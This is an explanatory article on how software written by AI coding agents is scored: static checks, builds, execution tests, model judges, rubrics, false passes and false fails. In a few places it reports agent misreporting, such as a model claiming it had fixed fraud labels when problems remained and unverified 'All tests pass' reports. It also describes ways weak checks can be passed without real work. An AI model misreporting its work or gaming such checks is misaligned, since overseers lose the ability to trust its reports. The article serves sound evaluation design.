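# Static checks and model judges in scoring software written by AI agents

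## How can software written by an agent be scored?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands on a computer. Someone asks it in ordinary language to fix a bug or add a feature, for example, and it works on the codebase until it has a result. Whoever runs the agent then has to decide whether the work is good. An experienced engineer can read the code for one change, but this soon becomes impractical for a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models three attempts each at 60 software tasks and scored every attempt against a list of written requirements, which required roughly 73,000 verdicts. Most scoring on this scale is therefore automatic. Either fixed code computes the verdict or another language model judges the work, and many schemes now use both.

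### What the agent leaves behind

The agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can run for hundreds of rounds, and it ends when the model replies with a message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

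When the agent finishes, there are four things to grade: the final files on disk, the patch, the transcript and the closing report. The patch is the set of changes the agent made to the codebase, which engineers usually view as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. The transcript is the full record of the attempt, with its messages, commands and their output. The closing report is the message that ends the agent's loop.

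A grader can only find faults in the material it receives. The software behind sudo L7 captures the transcript and every change since the agent's starting point, and this affects which agents pass. One task asked for trustworthy fraud labels in a training dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problem than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it claimed "I've fixed the fraud labeling" in the first line of its report when some known problems with the labels remained, and Heiner and colleagues record the attempt as a failure. A grader that received only the patch could not have seen that claim.

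The opposite mistake is to trust the agent's own report of the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, "All tests pass" in a coding agent's closing report is an unverified claim, and even a genuine passing run in the transcript may have happened before the agent's last edit.

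### Three kinds of grader

Anthropic sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human. Code-based graders apply a rule, such as comparing two pieces of text, running a test or looking up a row in a database. They are fast and cheap, they give the same answer every time, and when one goes wrong an engineer can usually find out why. They are also brittle. Anthropic describes a grader for CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, that penalized an answer of 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

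A model judge is a language model that gives a verdict on the agent's work. It can assess open-ended tasks and qualities that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as whether code is readable. But it costs more than running a script, it can give different verdicts on the same work, and somebody has to check it against human experts before trusting it. Each of these drawbacks can be small. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), the median cost was about half a cent per patch. When the judge scored the same patches five times, its verdict changed at least once on 4.8% of the individual requirements.

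Model judges differ a good deal in what they can do. The one that Gerek and colleagues used has no tools and only reads the task description, the patch and a list of requirements. The judge in sudo L7 is an agent that reads the transcript, inspects and runs the code, and for some tasks can open the finished application in a browser. Unlike a judge that runs code, one that only reads can work on any codebase straight away, because it doesn't need a machine on which the code will run.

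Human review is slow and expensive, and Anthropic is a little generous in calling it the gold standard, because people also need shared written criteria to give reliable verdicts. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three engineers at Google assess 52 patches for five bugs, each using requirements they had written alone. Their agreement was 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three new reviewers who shared one agreed set of requirements reached 0.66 on the same patches.

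Anthropic's own advice is to use fixed code where possible and models where necessary, and to save people for validation.

### Static checks, builds and execution tests

Fixed code can examine software in several ways, all called mechanical checks here. A task from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, shows the differences between them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the task's full text. The agent must add a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` to the file `src/logger.h` of a C++ program, and every warning in the program must go through it. Warnings must always appear on standard error, the output channel for diagnostics, even when the user hasn't turned on detailed output with `--verbose`.

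A static check inspects files without running the program. For this task, a one-line script could confirm that `src/logger.h` contains the text `LOG_WARNING`. Other static checks include linters, which flag suspicious or badly formatted code, and type checkers, which look for places where a program uses the wrong kind of value.

A build turns source code into a program that can run. Here the project's build command is `make configure compile`. Some of FrontierCode's checks are shell commands, which pass if they exit with code 0, the conventional signal for success.

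An execution test runs the program and compares its behavior with an expected result. For example, a test could run the program without `--verbose` on an input that triggers a warning, then check that the warning appears on standard error.

It is easy to ask for one of these and get another. Suppose a task requires a new build target, a named item that the build system can produce, such as a test program. (The warning task is close to this, since new tests must appear in the project's build definition, `test/CMakeLists.txt`.) A static check can search the build definition for the target's name. This takes milliseconds and needs no compiler, but it will also accept a target that points to a missing source file, or a name that occurs only in a comment. Building the target rules out both errors, but it takes longer and needs a working compiler and all the libraries the project depends on. An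 execution test is still needed to find out whether the resulting program does anything useful.

How much a build check catches depends heavily on the codebase. In *LLVM-Bench* (2026), whose tasks come from the very large LLVM compiler project, only 17.88% of the incorrect patches that could be applied to the code compiled, so a build check alone would catch most of them. *BC-Bench* (2026), which covers business software in a specialized language, found build failures in only 5.7% of failed attempts. Far more often, the patch built and changed the right part of the code but implemented the wrong fix.

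### Rubrics and criteria

Execution tests cannot check some requirements. In the warning task, several messages span more than one line, and the project's maintainer wanted each message to go through a single `LOG_WARNING()` call. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used `LOG_WARNING()` for the first line and wrote the remaining lines directly to standard error. The output is identical, so no execution test on the current program could tell the two versions apart. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of each message will go to the new destination. The maintainer treated this as a reason to refuse the patch.

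Grading such things consistently requires writing them down. A criterion is one statement about the work that a grader marks true or false, or sometimes partly met. A rubric is the list of criteria for a task. Shi and colleagues print an example rubric for a bug in which a program reads a variable before giving it a value. It has four requirements: set the variable, set it to the right default, do so in a particular C++ style, and make the change in the named file and not in the test. The style requirement is a choice, since a fix that sets the variable elsewhere might work just as well but would still miss that criterion.

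Criteria can also cover more than the code. Heiner and colleagues keep their actual criteria secret but wrote an example in which a user wants the system to acknowledge failed incoming messages as if they had succeeded, so that partner companies stop resending them. Following this request literally can lose the messages permanently. The criterion accepts either a design that prevents the loss or a clear warning to the user. A test suite could check for the safer design but not for the warning, which appears only in prose.

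Different criteria require different evidence. The rubric in *Trace2Eval* (2026) has 11 dimensions. Its judge can assess seven from source code, but the other four, including the interface and the presentation of information, require running the program or viewing it on screen. Rubrics can also combine model judgments with other checks. FrontierCode's rubrics include some criteria that a shell command can check and others that a model judges by reading the patch.

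Criteria rarely count equally. Gerek and colleagues give each one a weight from 1 to 3 and divide the weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight. With three criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1, a patch that misses only the criterion weighted 2 scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Other benchmarks add gating criteria, and an attempt that misses any of these fails entirely. In sudo L7, 374 of the 1,287 criteria are gating.

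### False passes and false fails

Any grader can accept work that does not meet the requirement (a false pass) or reject work that does (a false fail). Lu and colleagues use the statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative", while *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

Shi and colleagues had a model judge label 115 patches as valid or invalid, using a rubric that engineers had corrected. An AI repair agent had written the patches for 48 bugs at Google. Three human raters labeled the same patches and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a single label for each.

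| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, according to the raters | 41 | 3 (false fails) | 44 |
| Invalid, according to the raters | 22 (false passes) | 49 | 71 |
| Total | 63 | 52 | 115 |

The judge was right 90 times out of 115 (78%), but its rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. It was correct in 49 of its 52 rejections, while 22 of the 63 patches it accepted were bad. The judge would therefore be fairly safe to use for discarding poor patches, but not for approving patches for release.

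Fourteen of the 22 false passes were on patches that the human raters had initially disagreed about, so the human verdicts in the left-hand column are less certain than they look. All 115 patches had already passed the test that originally exposed the bug, so a grader that used only that test would have accepted all 71 invalid patches.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark that scores software with tests, are broken. Some have tests that fail correct work because they require details the task never mentioned. Others have tests that pass incomplete work because they check too little.

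It takes little effort to catch the worst faults in tasks and graders before any agent makes an attempt. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known good answer that every grader must accept. If a grader rejects it, the task or the grader is faulty. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also checked that a submission that changes nothing fails.

### Why one kind of grader is rarely enough

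Heiner and colleagues describe a password manager that has every feature the user requested but displays the saved passwords in plain text. It would pass tests of the requested features, though no competent engineer would ship it.

Wu and colleagues gave six agents 450 programming tasks whose instructions never mentioned security, then ran one set of tests for the requested functions and another that replayed known attacks. Depending on the agent, the code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but even the strongest agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compares prompts with and without security guidance, and on one of its tasks the code worked under every prompt but always stored a secret in plain text. Functional tests can also miss problems unrelated to security.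 *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, concludes that project maintainers would not merge many of the pull requests that pass the benchmark's tests.

Mechanical checks can detect insecure code, as Wu and colleagues did with execution tests. But somebody first had to think of each attack and write a test for it. A model judge prompted to look for security problems in general might detect a flaw that nobody had anticipated, but it might also miss one that a simple test would have caught.

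Gerek and colleagues found a case in which a model judge missed a basic syntax error. The task was to make certain methods in Astropy, a Python astronomy library, accept an additional type of data. One agent's patch did this, and the judge gave it 0.943 out of 1. But the patch also inserted a malformed line into an unrelated method, which prevented Python from loading the code. The malformed line was in the text given to the judge. An ordinary syntax check, which works on any Python project, would have flagged it without a test suite or any of the library's dependencies.

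## When should a rule decide, and when a model?

The malformed line in the Astropy patch was an easy case for a rule because no acceptable solution contains a syntax error. Few requirements are this clear-cut. Anthropic's advice to score with fixed code where possible is sound, but rubric writers still have to decide whether it is possible for each criterion.

### A procedure for choosing

It helps to start by writing the requirement in a sentence that doesn't mention a grader. "A spreadsheet can open the exported file" is a requirement. "The output contains quotation marks" is already a check, and not a very good one. Three questions then settle most cases:

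1. Can fixed code compute the verdict from the files, the patch or a run of the program? If the verdict depends on what something means, what it is for or how well it fits the codebase, use a model judge.
2. Could the agent have known about the requirement? If not, change the prompt or drop the criterion, because a different grader won't make it fair.
3. Would every acceptable solution pass the check? If not, loosen the check until they all do. If that turns out to be impossible, use a model judge.

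A requirement that gets a yes to all three should go to a rule.

Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, which found that an agent can fail through no fault of its own if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the tests look in one particular place. But the prompt doesn't have to state every requirement. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the current version of the benchmark that includes the warning task, has "thoroughness" criteria for requirements that an agent can infer from the instructions and the existing code. In one example, the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code, and the agent should also fix the same bug in a sibling part. An execution test can check both fixes. The agent can find the second bug by looking through the code, but in the Terminal-Bench task it had no way to find out where the script had to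 be saved.

Rules that are too exact reject good solutions, as when the CORE-Bench grader penalized 96.12. A tolerance would have fixed this. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) scores numerical answers as e^(−ε/τ), where ε is the relative error and τ is a tolerance, normally 0.001. With τ at 0.001, 96.12 would earn about 0.95 out of 1.

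Checking the steps an agent took is especially risky. Anthropic found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order were too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't foresee. It recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. Grading the result can also go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, even though Anthropic considers its solution better for the user.

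A criterion scored by a model still needs precise wording. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and it applies the same test to the criteria for model judges. It also suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

### What no program can decide

The first question also has a theoretical limit. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can take any program and decide whether its output has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that it holds for every program or for none.

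In a simplified version of the argument, suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it ever prints the word "error". Take any program P and write a wrapper that runs P with its output switched off, then prints "error". The wrapper prints "error" exactly when P finishes, so running the checker on the wrapper would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing had already proved that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

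Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, so it doesn't affect checks on their text, such as whether a file exists or whether a patch changes a certain folder. It also doesn't prevent anyone from running a program on one input with a time limit and looking at the result. It rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and a benchmark author only has to grade solutions to one task at a time.

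A check can also be useful without always being right. In *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach explain that automated reasoning about programs generally has to approximate, but that the right approximations still give guarantees. Tests cover only some inputs, so they can reveal errors but can't prove that there are none. A static analysis can cover every possible run, but sometimes gives no clear answer. For example, *Static Analysis* describes an analyzer that reports either that a program definitely always finishes or that the result is unknown. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for static analyzers and verifiers, so better engineering can reduce the approximation but not remove it.

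Choosing how to grade a program means choosing which mistake to risk. A test suite will pass some bad programs (false passes), while an analyzer that rejects everything it can't prove safe will reject some good ones (false fails). The analyzer may be the better choice for a security requirement, where one missed flaw can do serious harm.

Rice's theorem also applies to model judges, since they are programs too, so it is not a reason to prefer them over static checks. Models are useful here because nobody has managed to write a rule for qualities like "readable".

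### Eight quality checks for scientific code

PETSc is a library of more than 6,000 functions for scientific computing, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure whether AI agents use it as an expert would. They apply 14 evaluators to each program, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. First come four gates: the program must compile, run to the end, avoid memory errors and follow the library's basic rules of use. Two measurements follow, one of numerical accuracy and one of running time. The last eight evaluators assess quality:

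| Quality | Grader |
|---|---|
| Readability | Model |
| Documentation | Model |
| Choice of algorithm | Model |
| Code style | Model, with static analysis |
| Choice of solver | Model, with a heuristic |
| Best practices for PETSc | Model, with pattern matching |
| Error handling | Fixed code |
| Awareness of parallel computing | Fixed code |

Six of the eight use a model and two are deterministic. Zhang and colleagues reserve the model for qualities that are subjective or depend on meaning, and use fixed code wherever it can verify something directly. Running the gates first also saves money. Of 54 attempts, 25 failed a gate and scored zero, so no model had to evaluate them.

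A rule can check error handling even when the conventions are specific to one library. PETSc, for example, deprecated its old error-checking macro, `CHKERRQ`, in 2022 and now expects programmers to wrap calls in `PetscCall`, which fixed code can easily look for. Ordinary tests miss the old macro because programs that use it often compile, run and give the right answer. Of the 29 attempts that passed the gates, 20 scored exactly 0.30 out of 1 for error handling, mostly because the calls weren't wrapped.

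It is debatable whether the agents could have known about this convention. They received only a description of the problem and had one attempt, so they had to remember it from training. That seems fair in a benchmark of PETSc expertise, but a benchmark of how well agents follow instructions would have to show which macro to use, either in the prompt or in the surrounding code.

Choosing a different model to judge the other six changed the total score only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge identical programs, the total scores differed by 1.1 points out of 100 on average and 4.5 at most. But with the benchmark's default weights, the model determines only about a third of the total, so the two judges probably differed by an average of about 3 points out of 100 on the part they judged. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues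 have not yet compared the models' judgments with those of PETSc experts.

### FrontierCode's grading methods

FrontierCode divides the work on much the same principle. Lu and colleagues prefer tests for anything they can check deterministically, such as correctness, and a model for softer qualities, such as whether the code follows a preferred design. They also grade several things that most test suites ignore, including the agent's own tests and the size of its patch. The table matches each quality to its method:

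| Quality | Method | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behavior | Add test files to the codebase, run them and remove them | All the tests pass |
| Correct behavior on complex tasks | A model adapts the tests or the application code to the agent's solution, then the tests run | The adapted tests pass |
| No damage to existing features; clean build and style checks | Run a shell command | It exits with code 0 |
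| Useful tests written by the agent | Run the agent's tests on the original code | They fail |
| Limited scope | Check which files changed, how much and sometimes where | The changes stay within the limits |
| Code quality | A model reads the patch with a written prompt | The model's score reaches a threshold |

Running the agent's tests on the original code can catch tests that would pass whatever the code did. A test meant to detect a bug should fail while the bug is still there. This check works best when the old code runs but gives the wrong result, and it is much weaker for new features. In the warning task, any C++ test that calls `LOG_WARNING()` will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing else. A grader could catch some of these empty tests by running them on a deliberately broken version of the new function.

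Scope limits come in three forms. File limits specify which files the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. Size limits cap the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files modified. The third form, used where file and size limits are too crude, has a model assess the location or nature of a change, for example whether it stays inside a single function. A patch could satisfy every file and size limit and still rewrite the wrong function.

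Adapted tests allow for differences between good solutions. If a test calls a function named `export_csv` and the agent has named it `write_csv`, the test fails even if the function works. FrontierCode's mutagent tool uses a model to edit the test environment or the application code so that the two fit together. The tests then run as usual, so a rule still decides the verdict. However, a model that can edit the application code could repair a real error along with a harmless difference in naming. Where the task allows it, a test that runs the finished program from outside avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the names of internal functions.

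FrontierCode also labels each criterion a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers can concern correctness, performance or scope. If a patch fails any of them, a maintainer would refuse it, and it scores zero. Otherwise, it scores the weighted share of the rubric that it satisfies. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of an earlier version, adds that a run scores zero if the agent is caught looking up the solution online.

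An author has to decide separately how serious a fault is and how to detect it. The requirement about multi-line warnings, for example, is a blocker even though execution tests can't check it. Type safety, which a type checker can often verify, is usually a non-blocker.

Cognition kept these methods for FrontierCode 2.0 but added 43% more blocking criteria, and every model it compared scored lower than on version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The stricter rubrics probably contributed, but the tasks also grew, with reference solutions now changing 67% more files on average. Cognition doesn't separate the two effects.

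### An invented example: adding CSV export

The following task is invented, to show the procedure on a complete rubric. `shelf` is a small command-line program, written in Python, that keeps a catalog of someone's books. The command `shelf export` saves the catalog to a file in JSON, a common data format. To do this it calls an existing serializer, `book_to_fields()`, which turns each book into a set of named values. The agent receives this request:

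> Add CSV export to `shelf`, as `shelf export --format csv`. Document it in `docs/csv-export.md`. Don't add any dependencies, and only change files in `src/` and `docs/`. `make release` must still work.

CSV is a plain-text table format that spreadsheets can open, with commas between the values. A rubric for this task might have eight criteria:

| Requirement | Grader | Blocker? |
|---|---|---|
| `docs/csv-export.md` exists | Static check | No |
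| The project has no new dependency | Static check | Yes |
| The patch changes nothing outside `src/` and `docs/` | Static check | Yes |
| `make release` builds the program | Build | Yes |
| Titles with commas, quotation marks or line breaks export correctly | Execution test | Yes |
| The help text is clear | Static search of the help output, then model judge | No |
| Error messages are useful | Execution test, then model judge | No |
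| CSV export reuses `book_to_fields()` | Model judge | Yes |

A rule is suitable for checking the documentation file because the request gives its exact path. The rule establishes only that the file exists, so if the quality of the documentation matters, a model should judge it under a separate criterion.

Fixed code can check for new dependencies by comparing the project's dependency list, here `src/requirements.txt`, before and after the agent's changes. Running the execution tests on a machine that has only the old dependencies also helps, because an agent might import a package installed on its own machine without adding it to the list. The program would then crash on machines that lack the package.

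A static check can enforce the folder limit by comparing file paths, as with FrontierCode's file limits. The only complication is that `make release` creates files outside the two folders. The check should ignore these files, or it will reject every agent that took the precaution of trying the build.

A search for a `release` target in the `Makefile` would succeed even if the agent did nothing, because the target was there before the agent started. The grader has to build the release, and should do so from a clean copy so that a package left over from an earlier build doesn't count.

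A rule also works well for checking quoting, but it is easy to write the wrong one. CSV files put a title that contains a comma in quotation marks, because the comma would otherwise split the title into two columns. Some programs quote only the values that need it and others quote everything, and both are correct. A test that compares the output with an expected file character by character would reject one of them. A better test exports some titles that need quoting, reads the file back with Python's standard CSV reader and compares the results with the original titles.

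The help text needs both kinds of grader. Fixed code can run `shelf export --help` and check the output for the word `csv`. A model then judges whether someone who had never used the option would understand the explanation.

The request doesn't mention `book_to_fields()`, but the agent can find it by reading how JSON export works. Cognition lists reusing existing abstractions among the unstated preferences that come up repeatedly in engineering. The example makes reuse a blocker because if CSV export has its own copy of this code, a field that someone adds later may appear in one format and not the other.

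A search for the function's name would be a poor check of reuse. It would accept code that calls `book_to_fields()` and discards the result, and reject a patch that sensibly renamed the function and updated both formats. An execution test could temporarily add a dummy field to `book_to_fields()` and check whether it appears in the CSV file. That would catch the discarded result but still reject the patch that renamed the function, so a model that reads the patch is the better choice.

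Suppose each blocker has a weight of 2 and each other criterion a weight of 1, for a total of 13. A patch that fails only on the clarity of its help text scores 12/13, or 0.92. A patch that fails only on quoting would score 11/13, or 0.85, on weights alone, but the blocker rule reduces its score to zero. That seems right for an export feature that corrupts people's data.

### Splitting a vague criterion

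The criterion "Error messages are useful" is too vague for either kind of grader. One way to make it more precise is to choose specific mistakes a user might make. For `shelf`, these could be misspelling the format as `cvs` and trying to save the file in a folder that doesn't exist.

The next step is to find what all good solutions have in common. In both cases the program should exit with a nonzero code, print something on standard error, and not print a traceback, the listing Python produces when a program crashes. Fixed code can check all three. It shouldn't look for particular words such as "unsupported format", because "unknown format" would be just as good.

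The model judges the rest. Fixed code saves the two error messages and passes them to the model, which judges whether a user who has never seen the source code would know what went wrong and what to do next. The message "Error 22" would pass the mechanical check but fail the model's, while "Unknown format 'cvs': choose json or csv" would pass both.

The judge no longer has to work out from the code which message would appear, because it has the real one. If the program crashes with a traceback, the grader can record a failure without calling the model.

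### The case against "rules first"

People who look for a rule first may end up checking whatever is easiest to compute. The rule then measures a proxy that usually accompanies the requirement but isn't the same thing. An empty `docs/csv-export.md` satisfies the documentation rule. An agent could copy a whole CSV library into `src/` without changing the dependency list. A limit on patch size rewards restraint, but it can penalize an agent for writing thorough tests.

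Anthropic advises against grading the path an agent takes, but alongside that advice it prints an illustrative set of graders for a security fix, one of which requires the agent to open a file in `src/auth/` with a tool called `read_file`. An agent that read the same file with a shell command would fail that check. Anthropic says the example is meant to show the full range of graders and that real evaluations usually need fewer, but someone could easily copy it unchanged.

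Easy rules can also outweigh the criteria that matter. A patch that only creates an empty documentation file satisfies half of the criteria in the `shelf` rubric: the file exists, there is no new dependency, nothing outside the two folders has changed and the release still builds. By weight alone, this patch would score 7/13, or 0.54, even though it exports no books. The blocker rule reduces its score to zero.

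A static check that rejects a legitimate way of solving a task will reject it on every run, so agents that prefer that approach will look worse than they are. Audits of existing benchmarks have found many faulty checks of this kind. A model judge's random mistakes average out over repeated judgments, but its consistent biases don't.

These are good arguments for defining the requirement before choosing a check, but weaker ones for having a model judge everything, as the Astropy case showed. Most proxy rules can be kept and treated as only part of the requirement. In the `shelf` rubric, a rule would still check that `docs/csv-export.md` exists, and a model would judge whether a new user could export a catalog by following it.

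## How do mechanical checks give wrong verdicts?

An empty `docs/csv-export.md` passes the file check in the `shelf` rubric because the check looks only for a file, while the requirement is for documentation. Most wrong verdicts from mechanical checks come from checks that work as written but test for something narrower or broader than the requirement. A check that is too narrow causes false fails, and one that is too broad causes false passes. Several examples below are invented and again use `shelf`, the book catalog to which an agent adds CSV export.

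### Checks that reject correct work

Suppose the request had asked for documentation without saying where to put it, and the grader ran this command:

```sh
test -f docs/csv-export.md
```

An agent that documented the feature in `README.md` would fail, just as an agent could fail the Terminal-Bench tasks whose instructions didn't include where to save a script.

Exact strings cause similar trouble. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a task from Django, a Python web framework, in which a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The bug report asks only that it stop crashing. In simplified form, the test is:

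```python
assert widget.value_from_datadict(data) == "0-0-0"
```

A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash and fails the test.

A test can also depend on a name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints a case from Pylint, a Python linter, where the task is to show type hints in diagrams. The test file contains this line:

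```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The task description never mentions `get_annotation`. If the agent gives its function another name, Python can't load the test file, so none of the tests in it run.

The next check forbids `eval()`, a Python function that executes text as code. The exclamation mark reverses the result, so the check passes if the search finds nothing:

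```sh
! grep -rn "eval(" src/
```

It rejects this code, which does exactly what the rule's author wanted:

```python
# Don't use eval() here: the catalog may contain untrusted text.
fields = json.loads(line)
```

It would also reject a function called `retrieval()`, because that name ends in the same letters.

A one-character error in a grader can produce a wrong verdict. Anthropic mentions METR tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it, using `>` instead of `>=`. Models that followed the instruction therefore scored worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

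### Checks that accept incomplete work

The command `touch docs/csv-export.md` creates an empty file and satisfies the documentation check. Replacing `test -f` with `test -s` requires the file to have some content, but a single space is enough. Real benchmarks have subtler versions of this problem. *every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a Terminal-Bench task to merge two versions of a website. The tests compare the files' contents but never check that a merge took place, so an agent that found copies of the right files could paste them in.

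A forbidden call can hide behind another name. If the rule searches for `os.system(`, which runs a shell command, it will miss this:

```python
from os import system as run
run("sort " + path)
```

An agent may write this quite innocently, since renaming an import is ordinary Python.

Build checks can pass without building anything. If the request asks for a target that tests the export, this one is enough to make `make test-export` succeed:

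```make
test-export:
	@true
```

A command can exit with code 0 without doing any work, as `true` does. If a project has a folder called `docs` but no rule for building it, `make docs` reports that there is nothing to be done and exits with code 0. A grader that relied on this command would pass every agent, including one that did no work. The grader should build from a clean copy and also check for the product, such as a program that starts or a test report showing that a plausible number of tests ran.

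### Text patterns and syntax trees

Many of the mistakes with `eval(` come from treating a program as plain text. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, a structure that records which parts are calls, names, strings and so on. Python includes a parser, so a check for direct calls to `eval` needs only a few lines:

```python
calls = [n for n in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
         if isinstance(n, ast.Call)
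         and isinstance(n.func, ast.Name)
         and n.func.id == "eval"]
```

The two methods give different verdicts on these lines:

| Code | Should fail? | Text search for `eval(` | Syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| `# never use eval() here` | No | Fails it | Passes it |
| `retrieval(query)` | No | Fails it | Passes it |
| `eval (text)` | Yes | Passes it | Fails it |
| `e = eval; e(text)` | Yes | Passes it | Passes it |

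Checking the syntax tree corrects the first three verdicts. To correct the last, the check has to recognize that the variable `e` refers to `eval`. A stricter rule could flag every mention of `eval` outside comments and strings, but it would miss code that builds the name at runtime, as in `getattr(builtins, "ev" + "al")`.

Off-the-shelf scanners differ in how far they follow the code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compares three in its background section. Bandit inspects the syntax tree of a Python program. Semgrep applies patterns that look much like the code they match. CodeQL stores the program in a database and can trace a value from one function to another, for example from a web form to a database query. This tracing depends on lists of where dangerous data enters and where it does harm, and a fixed list won't suit every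 application.

Unlike a plain-text search, a check that uses a syntax tree needs code that parses. If a file contains a syntax error, there is no tree, and some scanners then report no findings. Lunghi and colleagues had to discard unparseable programs in one experiment because they would otherwise have looked clean. The grader should therefore confirm that the code parses before it counts an empty report as a pass.

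### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Suppose that `shelf` must never send the catalog over the network. A check that forbids `requests` and `urllib`, two common Python tools for web access, gives a false pass to code that uses `httpx`, `http.client` or the command-line program `curl`. A check that permits only `csv`, `json` and the project's own modules gives a false fail to code that imports the harmless standard module `io`. Both errors happen because the check's author left something off the list.

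A permitted list works best when someone can write the whole list in advance. The `shelf` request allows only existing dependencies and allows changes in only two folders, so both lists are complete from the start. But nobody can list every module that a good export feature might use. It would be better to check the network rule by running the program on a machine without network access, perhaps with a short forbidden list as an early warning.

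Lists of forbidden patterns have trouble catching missing code. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that scanners are good at finding dangerous code that is present, but a missing permission check often leaves no pattern to match. The check's author can instead require, say, that every function handling a web request has a `@login_required` marker. This catches the omission but also rejects a project that checks permissions in one central place.

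A pattern can also be dangerous in most programs and necessary in this one. BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, requires each server to accept connections from outside its container:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")
```

Semgrep has a rule against a setting that the specification required. Lunghi and colleagues showed models Semgrep's warnings as the models wrote code, and told them to give the task priority. The models still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which typically left the application unreachable. A grader that used the same rule would fail the applications that followed the specification.

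### How accurate are security scanners on AI-written code?

A scanner can miss insecure programs or raise false alarms on secure ones. Its recall is the share of insecure programs that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure. Precision means little unless you know how common insecure programs are. If 80% of all programs are insecure, a scanner that flags programs at random will have a precision of about 80%.

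Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs by three models and compared the flags with each benchmark's own security verdicts. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human labels on 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, an older model. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models in the first study, and for GPT-4o:

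| Study | Benchmark or scanner | Insecure programs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunghi and colleagues | SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 39% | 54% | 52% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 39% | 34% | 67% |

On BaxBench, the flagged programs were slightly less likely to be insecure than the average program. On RiskyPy, the scanners flagged most programs, whether or not they were secure. The percentages imply that they flagged about 90 of 96 insecure programs and 99 of 115 secure ones. RiskyPy is an extreme case because it includes only tasks on which a scanner had flagged a model's solution. Its security verdicts are also uncertain, because they come from a model judge, and the two experts who labeled 50 programs to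 validate that judge agreed on only 33. The verdicts on the other two benchmarks are more reliable because they come from security tests or working attacks.

Semgrep and CodeQL did better than chance on the GPT-4o programs, but the totals are misleading. Semgrep missed almost half of the vulnerable programs, and almost half of its flags were wrong. These two kinds of mistake happened to cancel out, so Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, close to the human reviewers' 61%. A benchmark that reports only the percentage of flagged programs would not show these mistakes.

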